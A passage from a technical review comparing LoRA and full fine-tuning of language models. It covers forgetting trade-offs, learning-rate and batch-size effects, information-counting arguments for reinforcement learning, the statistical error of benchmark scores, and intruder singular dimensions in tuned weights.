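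### Forgetting at equal learning

LoRA's higher general scores could be a side effect of learning less, since a model that barely changes will barely forget. To test this, Biderman and colleagues plotted each model's target-task score on the vertical axis and its general average on the horizontal. As training continues, a method's points trace a curve, moving up as the model learns and left as it forgets. If LoRA only learned less, its points would lie on the same curve as full fine-tuning's, but less far along. A better trade-off would put LoRA's curve to the right, with a higher general average at the same target score.

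The same comparison works with pairs of models that have similar target scores. In this table, LoRA has rank 256.

| Training | LoRA: target score | LoRA: general average | Full: target score | Full: general average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining (LoRA 20B tokens, full 4B) | 0.224 | 0.617 | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics pretraining (LoRA 16B tokens, full 4B) | 0.203 | 0.620 | 0.224 | 0.629 |
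| Code instructions (LoRA 4 epochs, full 8) | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.497 | 0.446 |

In code pretraining, LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning mostly because it learns less. After 20 billion tokens, its average score on general benchmarks was 0.072 higher than full fine-tuning's, but the difference was only 0.018 when the two methods had about the same HumanEval score. LoRA needed five times as much text as full fine-tuning to reach that score.

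In mathematics pretraining, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA. After 4 billion tokens, the fully tuned model had learned more than LoRA did at any point and had forgotten slightly less. With further training, its GSM8K score rose to 0.293, and its general average ended at 0.618, about the same as LoRA's. In mathematics instruction tuning, the two methods' curves are close together, but Biderman and colleagues judge the one for full fine-tuning to be better.

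LoRA's strongest result is on code instructions. The two models in the last row differ by 0.001 on HumanEval and by 0.185 on the general average. Full fine-tuning ran for twice as many epochs, and extra epochs increase forgetting, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the fully tuned model's general average had already fallen to 0.595 after one epoch. Comparing the HumanEval scores alone wouldn't reveal that the fully tuned model had lost most of its ability on everyday reasoning questions.

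Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting on code, and full fine-tuning a better one on mathematics. They add that the pattern varies by dataset, which makes it hard to say whether the methods differ fundamentally. That caution seems right because the study used only one base model and two datasets per subject. The apparent difference between code and mathematics may reflect something else, such as how far the training text is from ordinary English.

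### Weight decay, dropout and variety of solutions

Weight decay and dropout also limit how much training can change a model. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at every step, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Biderman and colleagues added each to full fine-tuning on the code instructions, at two strengths. With either technique, the model learned and forgot about as much as it did without it, except that weight decay made results worse after 8 and 16 epochs. Rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot much less.

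This shows that LoRA reduces forgetting more than two standard techniques do at the strengths tested. But neither technique is a strong baseline, because both are meant mainly to prevent overfitting, and weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. A harder test would compare LoRA with mixing some general text into the training data, which Biderman and colleagues mention as a common way to reduce forgetting but didn't try.

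"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also measures how varied the models' programs were. It generates 50 solutions for each HumanEval problem and counts the distinct ones, treating correct and incorrect solutions separately. In both groups, the original model produced the most variety and the fully fine-tuned model the least, with LoRA in between. The count is crude because it compares exact text, so two programs that differ only in a variable name count as distinct.

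Variety should be useful when a user can generate many solutions and keep any that works. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions is correct. If a model generates n solutions to a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose 4 of 256 solutions are correct. Then pass@1 is only 0.016, but pass@64 is 0.69, so a model that rarely succeeds at a problem can still do well if it makes enough varied attempts.

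Biderman and colleagues computed pass@k for the models trained for four epochs, using 256 solutions per problem and a temperature of 0.8. (Temperature controls how random the output is, and the scores given so far used 0.2.) Full fine-tuning beat LoRA at k = 1. According to the main text, rank-256 LoRA catches up at k = 64, but according to the appendix, full fine-tuning stays ahead at every k. Either way, LoRA's more varied output doesn't give it a lead. This also qualifies the match on code instructions, where rank-256 LoRA equalled full fine-tuning's best score at temperature 0.2 but did worse than full fine-tuning at 0.8.

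### A mixed instruction dataset

People often fine-tune a model on a broad mixture of instructions instead of a single subject. Biderman and colleagues tested this with Tülu-v2-mix, which has about 326,000 examples of conversation, step-by-step reasoning, science, mathematics and code. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, the original model scored 2.74 out of 10. After four epochs, rank-16 LoRA scored 6.00 and full fine-tuning scored 5.84. Every LoRA model was within one standard error of full fine-tuning, although those errors are large because there are only 80 conversations.

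The two methods were also close on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The best GSM8K scores were 0.335 for rank-256 LoRA and 0.324 for full fine-tuning, and the best MMLU scores were 0.509 for rank-64 LoRA and 0.507 for full fine-tuning. Rank still made some difference in mathematics, as rank-16 LoRA scored at most 0.280 on GSM8K.

Forgetting was mild, and which method forgot less depended on when training stopped. Full fine-tuning had the highest general average after two epochs (0.660, compared with 0.649 to 0.653 for LoRA) but the lowest after six (0.621, compared with 0.629 to 0.657). Full fine-tuning reached its best GSM8K and MMLU scores after two epochs, while LoRA needed four. So if each method stops at its best point, LoRA has no clear advantage in forgetting on this dataset.

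### The effect of the learning rate

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, repeated the mathematics instruction experiment on Llama-2-7B, training for one epoch with the same three LoRA ranks. They tried four learning rates for each method. When they compared the methods only at the learning rate that gave each its best mathematics score, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as before. When they included every learning rate and the checkpoints saved during training, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off, because at a lower learning rate it forgot less than LoRA and learned at least as much.

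They found the same thing on a GPT-2 model with about 123 million parameters, which they pretrained themselves. For every LoRA checkpoint, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs between learning and forgetting than lower ones, which is some evidence against the idea that low rank itself protects against forgetting.

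This doesn't overturn the earlier result on code, because Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off in mathematics, and Liu and colleagues list LoRA settings only for mathematics. But it raises a doubt about the large gap on code instructions. Full fine-tuning's best learning rate for code was five times its best rate for mathematics, and two other rates gave at least 90% of the best HumanEval score. If one of these was lower than the best rate, it might have produced a model that programmed nearly as well and forgot much less.

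Two fully fine-tuned models can fit the same data equally well and forget different amounts, depending on their learning rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, on conversations with an assistant. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original model's. These experiments didn't include LoRA.

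### Results on other models

Llama-2-7B is an old model, and the size of these effects may be different in newer ones. Developers have generally pretrained newer models for much longer, and Rofin and colleagues build on earlier evidence that longer pretraining makes a model forget more during fine-tuning.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the largest newer comparison, also found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, but the gap was small. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four customer tasks. In 72 matched comparisons, LoRA never had a lower loss than full fine-tuning on held-out examples. But it typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the remaining gap shrank as models got larger.

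These runs were short and used datasets far smaller than the 20 billion tokens of code. O'Neill and colleagues also found little benefit from ranks above 64, which seems to conflict with the earlier code results. However, they kept α at 32 as they raised the rank, so the multiplier α/r shrank, and they didn't retune the learning rate for each rank. Biderman and colleagues had found that high ranks helped only when α increased with rank.

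The evidence on forgetting is more mixed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), where LoRA showed no advantage in forgetting less, compares the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices. It counts the questions each model newly gets right (gains) and newly gets wrong (losses). On a set of medical exam questions, LoRA had 193 gains and 286 losses, while full fine-tuning had 191 gains and 264 losses. On the three other datasets, the two methods had identical gains, and their losses differed by at most 12 questions. The adapters left out the feedforward matrices, so this setup differs somewhat from the LoRA that most people now use.

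LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), where BERT-base, a small model from 2018, learned several language tasks one after another. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. The fully tuned model still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned more to begin with.

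LoRA seems to forget less than most other methods that train only a small number of parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six such methods, but not full fine-tuning, and LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, which used a small-capacity adapter on a Qwen model, LoRA forgot the most, and its selected learning rate was unusually high.

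## When scores match and what a match establishes

LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in the long code and mathematics runs, but there is no measurable gap in other training. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines looked for the conditions under which LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning, and as quickly, and concluded that most post-training meets them. Their evidence is mainly losses and rewards, and two models can match on both while behaving very differently on other inputs.

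### The conditions for a match

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward modules. The main supervised runs each made one pass through their data, which came from Tulu 3 (instructions) and OpenThoughts3 (worked reasoning). The team tried a range of learning rates in every condition and plotted the lowest loss that any rate had reached at each step. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining gaps.

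High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curves. In both, loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks soonest. On a one-billion-parameter model, though, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which Thinking Machines thinks may be random variation.

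The first condition is that the dataset fits within the adapter's capacity. Earlier work on synthetic facts found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Memorizing a dataset takes at most as many bits as the model's total log loss on its first pass through the data, which for text is usually around 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so by this estimate it could memorize about 1.4 billion tokens.

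The estimate fits only some of the results from Biderman and colleagues. Their rank-256 adapters could hold about 1.3 billion bits, far too few for 20 billion tokens of code, and LoRA did fall behind full fine-tuning there. But their code instruction data had only 73 million tokens. A rank-64 adapter could hold about 320 million bits, and it still did much worse than rank 256. Storage can't have been the limit there, especially since learning a general skill should take less capacity than memorizing every example. According to Thinking Machines, how much capacity supervised training needs is an open question.

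LoRA also needs adapters on all layers, especially the feedforward ones, which hold most of a model's parameters. Adding attention adapters to feedforward adapters did not improve results further.

LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit to sweeps over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggests a factor of around 15, because LoRA's matrix B starts at zero and changes to its matrix A have little effect until B has grown. Nobody has explained why the factor is about ten. One calculation predicts a factor equal to the model's width divided by 2α, or 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32.

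Rank hardly affects the best learning rate, partly because of how LoRA scales its update. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Each matrix has the same expected change at the first step, so the expected change in the average doesn't depend on the rank. Early in training, the learning curves for different ranks were so close that the team worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank setting.

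### The penalty for large batches

The remaining condition is a moderate batch size. A batch is the set of examples whose gradients are averaged for each training step. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA had a higher loss than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, and the gap widened as batches grew. Raising the rank didn't remove this gap. At a batch size of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank during training.

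Thinking Machines thinks the likely cause is that LoRA trains a product of two matrices. Let G be the gradient for the whole weight matrix and η the learning rate. In ordinary gradient descent, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. LoRA changes B by −ηGAᵀ and A by −ηBᵀG, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns (and α/r is left at 1 for simplicity). Multiplying out the new B and A shows that their product changes by

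−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG) + η²GAᵀBᵀG

The part in brackets is G distorted by the current values of A and B, and the last term grows with the square of the learning rate. Higher rank makes A and B larger, but every update is still made through their product. A larger batch means fewer steps over the same data, and so fewer chances to correct the distortion. This could plausibly explain the penalty, but the experiments didn't isolate the cause. The penalty may matter little in practice, since both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

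### Counting bits in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train the Llama-3.1-8B base model on problems from GSM8K and MATH, rewarding correct answers. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. It also did well over a wider range of learning rates. The team chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what the model learned from reinforcement learning. They then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. With the best learning rate for each setting, training progressed almost identically for full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank.

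They had expected this result from an argument about information. In the policy-gradient methods they used, the model writes several solutions to a problem. Each solution contributes the gradient of its own log probability, multiplied by a single number called the advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. The gradient of the log probability depends only on the model and the text it happened to write. All the information about which answers are correct comes from the rewards, and a reward that is either right or wrong carries at most one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each, so

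10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten for every bit.

The upper limit on information follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which implies that an update can't contain more information about the reward rule than the rewards do. The actual amount is usually lower. If the model solves a problem in 90% of its attempts, each reward carries only 0.47 bits, and a problem it always or never solves contributes none.

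Other steps in the argument are assumptions. The one-bit limit applies to a policy-gradient method with a single right-or-wrong reward at the end of each attempt, and Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract much more information per attempt. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from long training on artificial data and may not hold for a rank-1 adapter trained briefly.

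The counting argument's biggest assumption is that an adapter with enough storage can also make the change the task needs. A message of a few bits, such as an instruction to answer in French, could require changes throughout a network. Thinking Machines' results show that storage isn't sufficient. In reinforcement learning on MATH, attention-only adapters did worse than feedforward ones, although even at rank 1 they have about a million parameters on this model, three times the 320,000 bits. The counting argument makes the rank-1 result less surprising but doesn't guarantee it.

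The 320,000 bits may also greatly overstate what the model had to learn. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 GSM8K problems with four solutions each, three times over, or at most 90,000 bits by the same count. Their 13-parameter adapter produced much of the improvement with only 208 bits.

Thinking Machines also predicts from this argument that LoRA could reproduce the result of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question. That is about 5.3 million solutions, and so at most 5.3 million bits if each reward carries one, and a low-rank adapter has more parameters than that.

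### Replications and counter-examples

Hugging Face repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment in its guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' results. It trained SmolLM3-3B, its own three-billion-parameter model, for 500 steps, using rank-1 LoRA and a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. The reward curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning matched during training, but the guide gives no scores on new problems.

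Baseten (2025) found LoRA's capacity limit in supervised training. On a clinical note-writing task, LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Baseten's later study of nine models found a small but consistent gap in favour of full fine-tuning, so the earlier match at rank 8 and above may partly reflect a coarser measurement.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of a match in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 random seeds for each method. Before the runs, they decided to call the methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 2 percentage points of zero. With learning rates set in advance, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95,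 so the test was inconclusive. They then tuned each method's learning rate on separate examples and repeated the comparison. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the interval lay well inside the 2-point margin.

Both pairs of learning rates had the recommended ten-to-one ratio, but the second pair was four times lower. Keeping that ratio is therefore not enough if both rates are too high, because this hurts LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

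A similar problem affects many proposed improvements to LoRA. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA can still be less accurate than full fine-tuning and that its own variant substantially narrows the gap. But *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares ten LoRA methods, including LoFT, and finds that they peak at similar scores once each has a suitable learning rate. On commonsense reasoning with a small Gemma model, all ten peaked at about 37%.

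Tuning the learning rate separately for each method doesn't always close the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) reports experiments that did this on DeiT-Tiny, a small image model. Rank-128 LoRA appeared to match full fine-tuning of the same matrices in three runs, where its average loss was 0.003 lower, but in ten new runs it had the higher loss nine times, and the two methods failed an equivalence test. Too few parameters can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA still had a higher loss in all three runs at a rank equal to the model's width, where it trains a third more parameters than full fine-tuning.

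The counter-examples in reinforcement learning are harder to interpret because these studies didn't tune each method separately. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek reasoning models and averaged their scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The original model scored 40.5%, rank-32 LoRA 42.5% and full fine-tuning 44.9%, and rank-1 adapters limited performance. But all methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which can't be best for both LoRA and full fine-tuning if their best rates differ tenfold. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) uses the same models and training problems with a rate of 10⁻⁶ and reaches the opposite conclusion, that LoRA suits reinforcement learning better than full fine-tuning if α is well chosen.

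In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems and scored it on problems of the same kind. LoRA scored 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64 but failed at higher ranks, scoring 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed. Larger batches also made LoRA worse, and its score at rank 64 fell to 8.7% when the batch size doubled from 64 to 128. Each run made one pass through the data, so a larger batch also meant fewer training steps, though low-rank LoRA still learned under the same conditions.

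This result supports the claim that rank 1 is enough, but challenges the assumption that a higher rank does no harm. Thinking Machines used the same base model but saw almost identical progress at every rank it tested. The obvious difference is the learning rate, which Thinking Machines tuned for each rank and Kazakov and Javat kept the same at every rank. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning it could move the point of collapse.

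### How much error a score contains

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so a model's score is partly luck. If a model would get a proportion p of all such questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score of 0.64 on GSM8K's 1,319 questions is 1.3 percentage points. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error can be as high as 3.9 points, when the score is 0.5.

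If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either score, or about 1.9 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on HumanEval. A 95% confidence interval extends almost twice that far in each direction, so two models with identical HumanEval scores near 0.5 could differ by more than 10 points in their true ability.

Scores on the contest problems that researchers often use to test reasoning are even less precise. *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a training method based on self-reflection, reports that full fine-tuning scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of that accuracy. The difference is about 1.6 points, or half a problem, which is much smaller than the standard error of 8 points for a score of 73.3% on 30 problems.

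When both models answer the same questions, the errors partly cancel, and how much they cancel depends on how often the models disagree. Let b be the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. The standard error of the difference is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Suppose each model solves 82 of the 164 HumanEval problems. If each solves five problems that the other misses, the standard error of the difference in scores is 1.9 points. If each solves 40 that the other misses, it is 5.5 points. You can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

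A small test will rarely detect a difference between two methods, so the lack of a clear difference isn't evidence that they are equal. That is why Alderete and colleagues decided in advance the largest difference they would count as equivalent. Their test had 1,709 prompts, which gave each run a standard error of about 0.9 points, and they reduced the uncertainty by averaging 15 runs. With one run per method, scores near 50% and independent errors, a test would need about 3,400 questions to establish equivalence within 2 points, even if the scores were identical.

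These formulas account only for variation from the choice of questions. Retraining the same model with a different random seed adds more variation, which can be much larger in reinforcement learning. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. With that much noise, a match between rank-1 LoRA and full fine-tuning on one seed is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

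### Equal scores from different updates

Even if two models would still score equally on a larger test of the same kind, they may differ on inputs that the test doesn't contain. For example, say a model has two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, one output, and pretrained weights of (0, 0). One update adds (1, 0), which makes the output x₁. Another adds (1, 5), which makes it x₁ + 5x₂. If x₂ is zero in every test input, the two updated models give the same outputs. Both give 3 for the input (3, 0), but for (0, 1) the first gives 0 and the second gives 5.

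LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce this pair of updates from the same data. Suppose the training inputs also lie on the first axis and the correct output is x₁. Full fine-tuning never changes the second weight, because that weight's gradient is proportional to x₂, which is always 0. Its update is therefore (1, 0). In rank-1 LoRA, B is a single number here and A is a row of two random numbers, say (0.2, 1). In a variant called LoRA-FA, A stays fixed. If α/r is 1, B must then reach 5 to fit the data, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the update is 5 × (0.2, 1) = (1, 5). In ordinary LoRA, A trains too, and with small steps and equal learning rates the second weight ends near 1, a smaller side effect that the test still can't detect.

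Two updates to a weight matrix give the same outputs on a set of inputs if their difference maps each of those inputs to zero. If the inputs to a layer of width 4,096 span only 500 directions during a test, the updates can differ in any way along the other 3,596 without changing the layer's outputs. Real inputs rarely leave a direction completely unused, but many directions may matter too little to affect a score.

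Equal accuracy means only that two models get the same number of questions right, not necessarily the same questions. If two models each answer 844 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions correctly, their results could still differ on as many as 950, because each could solve all 475 that the other misses.

Equal loss doesn't imply equal accuracy, nor does equal accuracy imply equal loss. Suppose a test has two questions with two options each. One model assigns the correct option a probability of 0.6 on both questions, and another assigns it 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Their average log loss is the same because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.4, but the first model gets both questions right and the second gets only one.

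Identical answers to every test question would be much stronger evidence than matching scores that two models had learned the same thing, but only for questions like those in the test. The models can still behave very differently on other kinds of questions. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) fine-tunes an image model to recognize pet breeds. At the best learning rate for each method, LoRA reached 91.91% and full fine-tuning 91.20%. On CIFAR-100, which contains images of everyday objects in 100 categories, the LoRA model then scored 51.91% and the fully fine-tuned model 5.01%. Guessing would give 1%.

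Differences outside the trained task can be subtler. In one experiment, Alderete and colleagues trained models to give a verdict followed by a short reason, and the models scored 82.7% with LoRA and 82.6% with full fine-tuning. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, the LoRA models wrongly flagged 29.1% as unsafe and the fully tuned models 34.2%. On toxic prompts, the LoRA models correctly flagged 88.4% and the fully tuned models 93.0%. The LoRA models were therefore more permissive on these new prompts, though with only nine runs per method, chance may explain part of the difference.

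Equal weights would guarantee that all the other measures were equal too. The reverse isn't true, because different weights can compute the same function. Reordering the units inside a feedforward module, for example, changes its matrices but not its output. A difference in weights is therefore a reason to test behaviour further, and it doesn't by itself show that behaviour differs. Thinking Machines provides evidence on only some of these kinds of equality:

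| Kind of equality | Evidence in *LoRA Without Regret* |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rewards on GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath, and scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Loss | Log loss on Tulu 3 and OpenThoughts3 |
| Answers to each question | None |
| Behaviour off the task | None |
| Weights | No comparison of LoRA's updates with those of full fine-tuning |

The study also found that, under both methods, the models' written reasoning grew longer and the models learned to backtrack and check their work. This is some evidence of similar behaviour on mathematics, but it is not evidence about forgetting.

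Thinking Machines offers one theoretical reason to expect a wider similarity. When training takes a small gradient step on one example, the effect on another example is proportional to the dot product of their gradients. If adapters on all layers keep these dot products about the same as in full fine-tuning, up to a common scale, the two methods will at first change the model's predictions in about the same way on every input, including inputs far from the task.

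The approximation fails in the two-input model. The gradients for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0 in full fine-tuning, but with A = (0.2, 1) their dot product in LoRA is 0.2, so training on the first input also changes the output for the second. With many random rows in A, these unwanted effects mostly average out, which suggests that high-rank LoRA starts out closer to full fine-tuning than rank-1 LoRA does. The approximation applies only before the weights have moved far. Thinking Machines uses it to explain why LoRA works best with adapters on all layers, but didn't test whether the finished models agree on inputs outside the task.

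## New singular vectors in LoRA-tuned weights

Thinking Machines compared losses and rewards, which depend only on a model's outputs. Biderman and colleagues also analysed the weights of a fully fine-tuned model. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the weights that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce when their scores are similar. LoRA often gives a weight matrix strong singular vectors unlike any it had before training, but full fine-tuning rarely does.

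### A high-rank update that barely changes the spectrum

The spectrum of a matrix is its list of singular values from largest to smallest. For the run that trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python, Biderman and colleagues compared the spectra of a query matrix in layer 26 before training, the same matrix after training, and the update ΔW. The spectra before and after training were nearly identical. The update's spectrum had a similar shape on a smaller scale. In each of the three matrices, it took more than 1,500 of the 4,096 singular vectors to account for 90% of the variance.

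They then applied the 90% measure to updates throughout the network. The high ranks reported earlier, 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA runs, were present after 0.25 billion tokens and rose with further training. Ranks were higher in feedforward matrices than in attention ones, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle.

An update can have high rank and still leave the spectrum almost unchanged if all its singular values are small. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW to a matrix moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. For example, an update whose 4,096 singular values are all 0.01 has full rank, but it moves no singular value of the matrix by more than 0.01.

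The actual change is often much smaller than this limit. Biderman and colleagues illustrate this by taking two 1000 × 1000 matrices of independent random numbers with variance 1 and adding a tenth of the second to the first. The largest singular value is about 63 for the first matrix and about 6.3 for the added part. The entries of the sum are also independent and have variance 1.01, so its singular values are only about 0.5% larger than those of the first matrix. The largest rises by about 0.3, although the added part has rank 1,000.

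A high-rank update doesn't necessarily mean the model learned many things, because random noise also has high rank. A 4096 × 4096 matrix of noise needs about 51% of its singular vectors, or roughly 2,090, to account for 90% of its variance, which is not far from what the query matrix needed. An update could therefore combine a few useful directions with a lot of change that does nothing for the task. Biderman and colleagues likewise write that their result doesn't rule out good low-rank solutions, but shows that full fine-tuning doesn't typically find them. They analysed only continued pretraining and thought that instruction tuning might produce lower-rank updates.

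Some evidence supports that guess. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) fully fine-tuned two newer models for 1,000 steps and measured how widely the updates were spread, using a participation ratio. This ratio is usually the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. It equals n when n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The ratio was roughly 385 for Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for Llama-3.1-8B, while pure noise in a 4096 × 4096 matrix would give about 2,048. So the updates were much more concentrated than noise, but still spread over more directions than even a rank-256 adapter can use.

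A spectrum also contains no information about singular vectors. The matrix M used earlier, with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), has the same singular values, 10 and 5, as the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 5), but the two matrices respond most strongly to different inputs. Finding out whether fine-tuning kept the pretrained directions therefore requires comparing the singular vectors.

### How to count intruder dimensions

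Shuttleworth and colleagues call a singular vector y of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it has low cosine similarity to every singular vector xᵢ of the pretrained matrix:

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

The researcher chooses a threshold ε between 0 and 1. The definition as printed omits the absolute value, but *Beyond LoRA* (2026) includes it.

The counting procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of the pretrained and tuned matrices.
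2. Take the k singular vectors of the tuned matrix that have the largest singular values.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each one to every pretrained singular vector, and keep the best match.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if its best match is below ε.
5. Repeat for every weight matrix in the model and add up the counts.

The threshold ε sets how similar a vector can be to a pretrained direction and still count as an intruder. At ε = 0.5, each pretrained direction accounts for less than a quarter of an intruder's squared length. This threshold is still far above 0.06, the typical highest cosine similarity between a random direction and any pretrained one in 4,096 dimensions. Only the top k singular vectors are checked. Most of the published counts use k = 10, because the top singular vectors have the largest effect on the matrix's output.

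Suppose the top five vectors of a tuned matrix have best matches of 0.98, 0.21, 0.97, 0.62 and 0.95. With k = 5, there is one intruder at ε = 0.5 and two at ε = 0.7. With k = 1, there are none at either threshold.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also plot the similarities as a grid, with a column for each of the top ten tuned vectors and a row for each of the top ten pretrained ones. For full fine-tuning, the high values lie along the diagonal, which means each tuned vector matches the pretrained vector of the same rank. Matching vectors also have similar singular values. For LoRA, the grid has blank columns where there are intruders, and each intruder moves the old vectors ranked below it down one place.

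A low best match can also arise when an update mixes old directions, which happens easily if their singular values are nearly equal. For example, if W0 has rows (5.01, 0) and (0, 5) and the update has rows (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0), the update is only 2% as strong as W0, but it turns the singular vectors by about 44 degrees and lowers their best match to 0.72. Both new vectors still lie in the plane of the two old ones. A vector must mix at least five old directions before its best match can fall below 0.5, so a strict threshold excludes some of these cases, but not all.

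Singular values in real models are often close enough together for mixing to matter. Wedin's theorem limits how far the top singular vectors can turn if the update is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring singular values. Xie and Alanwar found that none of the 9,840 LoRA-tuned matrices they checked met this condition. A direct test for mixing would measure how much of each suspected intruder lies in the space that the top pretrained vectors span together.

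The procedure as written compares only output singular vectors, so it would miss a new input direction attached to an old output direction. It also treats all intruders alike. *VeFA* (2025) finds that in RoBERTa-Large, the number of intruders in a layer doesn't always rise and fall with the strength of the update along new directions.

### Which models contain intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks: MultiNLI, QQP, WinoGrande, SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), SIQA (questions about social situations) and FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim). They put LoRA adapters on every linear layer, with ranks from 1 to 64 and α = 2r. Each run lasted at most five epochs.

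The LoRA models consistently had intruders among their top ten singular vectors at ranks up to 16, but few or none at rank 64. The fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even at thresholds of about 0.6 to 0.9, so their strongest directions had barely moved.

For larger models, the team used checkpoints that others had released. They compared two fully fine-tuned versions of the original Llama-7B with a rank-16 LoRA version and a rank-64 QLoRA version, all tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset. QLoRA is LoRA with the frozen weights stored in compressed form. For Llama-2-7B, they used the code and mathematics models from Biderman and colleagues.

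These Llama models had intruder dimensions at ranks as high as 256. Biderman and colleagues also trained a rank-2048 model on mathematics for the comparison, and it had none. Its counts across different thresholds were close to those for full fine-tuning.

Xie and Alanwar have since repeated the count on newer models, with k = 10 and ε = 0.5. They trained each LoRA model for 1,000 steps on mathematics or general instructions, again with α = 2r. They report the share of matrices that contain at least one intruder, rather than the number of intruders.

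| Model | Method | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | LoRA, r = 256 | 91% |
| Mamba-2.8B | LoRA, r = 256 | 45% |
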